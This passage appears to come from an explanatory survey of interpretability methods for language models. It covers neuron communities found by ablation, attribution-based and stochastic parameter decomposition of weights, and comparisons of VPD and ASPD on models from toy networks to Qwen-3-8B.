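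One community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing these six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except these six and four of the general-purpose neurons caused a median divergence of only 0.053. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

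Removing everything except the general-purpose neurons caused a divergence of 3.15, which is smaller than the divergence from removing only the six. The other neurons in those layers may push towards different words when the six are missing.

To see how the six neurons contribute to the output, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 on-off combinations on 100 texts. They kept the other neurons in those layers off throughout, except for the general-purpose ones.

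| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the group's function when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. This is the same redundancy as between A and B in the four-unit network. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

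For 10.3% of new texts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 3.3%, a single community passed in 12 or more layers together. Most of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified have narrow purposes, such as completing a fixed phrase or suppressing one particular word. Only 2.9% of the classified communities handle grammar, but they account for 15.3% of the texts that the classified communities covered.

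The 10.3% figure needs a comparison because many communities are tested on each text, each in many combinations of layers, so some could pass by chance. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of texts, and the real ones covered 9.9%. This suggests that it matters which neurons are grouped together, but chance or a single powerful neuron could account for part of the coverage.

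The same experiment compared ways of scoring neurons before grouping them. Scoring by gradient × activation gave 9.9% coverage, and the gradient alone gave 6.3%. The activation alone gave 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a neuron's activation is a weak indicator of its importance.

Even when a community passes, it explains only part of the prediction, because attention and all the other layers keep working normally. The method also covers only neurons at the last word of each text, so it misses computation at earlier words. Shilov and colleagues don't claim to know whether the remaining 90% of texts depend on groups the method failed to find or on computations that no small group of neurons carries out.

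### The case for scoring weights

Braun and colleagues argue against looking for a network's mechanisms in either neurons or learned features, because activations are the results of those mechanisms, which are themselves in the weights. A direction in activation space can show that the network represents something, but not which calculation produced it or what the next layer does with it.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that one pattern of weights implements this knowledge, even if the weights are scattered over many neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along that pattern would change the output on inputs that involve the colour of the sky, and removing the pattern would have no effect on other inputs.

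Researchers can also score a change in the weights rather than the weights themselves. Matryoshka Attribution, for example, ranked parts of the changes made by fine-tuning according to their effect on a model's behaviour.

Weight pruning already scores weights one at a time, but a single weight is as arbitrary an element as a single coordinate if each mechanism uses thousands of them. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues propose, instead writes all the network's weights θ as a sum of components:

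θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each component has a value for every weight in the network. Training adjusts the components towards three aims:

- *Faithfulness*: the components must add up to the original weights. This is a different requirement from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour.
- *Minimality*: on any one input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
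- *Simplicity*: each active component should use as little machinery as possible. In practice, the method penalises weight matrices of high rank. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, since it reads from one direction and writes along one direction.

To encourage minimality, APD scores every component on each input using the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's more closely.

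### Weight components in the four-unit network

We can apply these aims to the weights that carry x to units A, B, C and D, which are 1, 1, 3 and 1. One candidate component, (1, 1, 0, 1), contains the weights for A, B and D and reproduces F on every input by itself. The weight for C can go into a second component, (0, 0, 3, 0), that is never needed. Leaving C's weight in the first component would also reproduce F, but the simplicity penalty would be higher.

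The network uses the weights for A, B and D on every input, so a method that separates mechanisms by when they are used keeps those weights together.

A sparse autoencoder would group the units even more coarsely. As x varies, the four activations move along the direction (1, 1, 3, 1), so one feature is enough to reconstruct all of them. The table shows how removing each element changes F at x = 1.

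| Elements scored | Effect of removing each one |
|---|---|
| Units A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 0, −0.5 |
| One learned feature, (1, 1, 3, 1) | 0.5 |
| Weight components (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0.5 and 0 |

The learned feature gets credit for the full change in F, but most of its direction comes from C, which has no effect on F. The weight components correctly separate out C. Either choice removes the ambiguity between A and B, but also hides that D works against the output. Larger elements make the scores easier to add up but can hide opposing effects inside an element.

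### What APD found in toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they knew. In the superposition model, the mechanisms are the columns of W, one for each input feature. With 40 features and ten hidden units, the components APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would be perfect), but were about 6% too short.

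The second test was a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Each function used several neurons and each neuron contributed to several functions, so ranking the neurons could not have separated the functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. When Braun and colleagues removed half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. The error was much larger when they also removed the components for the active inputs. Some components also partly computed a second function.

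In the third test, they split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

The method did well on problems that other methods fail to solve, but it often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and Braun and colleagues considered it suitable only for toy models. It also required a lot of computing resources, because each component is as large as the network itself.

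APD's reliance on gradients is a more basic weakness. Suppose that, during training, one component of the four-unit network contains only the weights for A and B. Saturation gives this component a score of zero at x = 1, so APD would probably leave it out, even though removing it lowers F by 1. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest Integrated Gradients or learned masks as possible replacements.

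### Scaling up the decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed, by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size is the product of a column and a row, so 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers describe it completely. The method also replaced the gradient scores with a second network trained to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* on each input, a number between 0 (safe to remove) and 1 (needed in full).

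Christensen and Smith (2025) extended this method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that copies repeated patterns. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), split the model's 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which remained in use. An average of 205 subcomponents had some causal importance at each word.

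VPD sets a stricter standard for removing a subcomponent than a learned mask does. Suppose one part of a network adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a mask trained to keep the smallest sufficient set would drop both. But removing only the first lowers the output by 1. VPD requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is wholly or partly removed, so it would mark both as important. It cannot try every combination, so it uses gradients to search for the one that changes the output most.

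**Six parts can make one prediction.** Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". They did this both with and without the search for damaging combinations.

| Parts treated as important | Probability of "her", other parts reduced to their importance values | Probability of "her", most damaging combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the search | 0.895 | under 0.0005 |
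| 150, found with the search | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the intact model, the probability is 0.586. The smaller set makes sense as an explanation. Some of its parts carry the idea of "female" from "princess" to the next word, and others respond to the verb by preparing the model to predict a pronoun. The set also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But it leaves out the parts that suppress other answers, so the wrong combination of the remaining parts can override it completely.

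Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most methods test a circuit by removing everything else at once. This is a serious concern for small circuits that outperform the full model. But the damaging combinations never occur in ordinary use, when every part is present, so they show only that parts outside the six could change the answer, not that those parts contribute to it in the intact model.

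Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete resistance to such combinations would be undesirable, and their decomposition doesn't have it. After 20 steps of searching for damage, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Even without a search, the important subcomponents, weighted by their importance values, predicted text only about as well as the original model had after 9.4% of its training.

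The decomposition also gives a reason to doubt that attention heads are natural elements to score. One head in the model mostly attends to the previous word, and several others do so to a lesser degree. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of subcomponents that produces this behaviour across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix hardly changed it. Scoring each head separately would divide this one mechanism into several pieces.

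Researchers still need an attribution method after splitting up the weights. To trace how one subcomponent affects another, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply its activation by a gradient and by its causal importance. They warn that this gradient is still a local measure, which saturated attention can distort.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combined weight decomposition with learned features in a method called ASPD. Each weight component is switched on by one learned feature, which gives a clue to what the component does. The active components are trained to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, instead of the model's final output. This made it practical to decompose single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B, and all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together.

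To test whether the components were easy to interpret, Cao and colleagues asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which a component was active and one from a different component. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also removed the components with the largest estimated effects on a chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than random.

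The gap between the methods is large, but Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They also applied VPD to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had applied it to a whole model. ASPD drops VPD's requirement that unimportant components can be removed in any combination. Its components are therefore easier to interpret and edit, but they are weaker evidence that the model's computation is divided in the same way.
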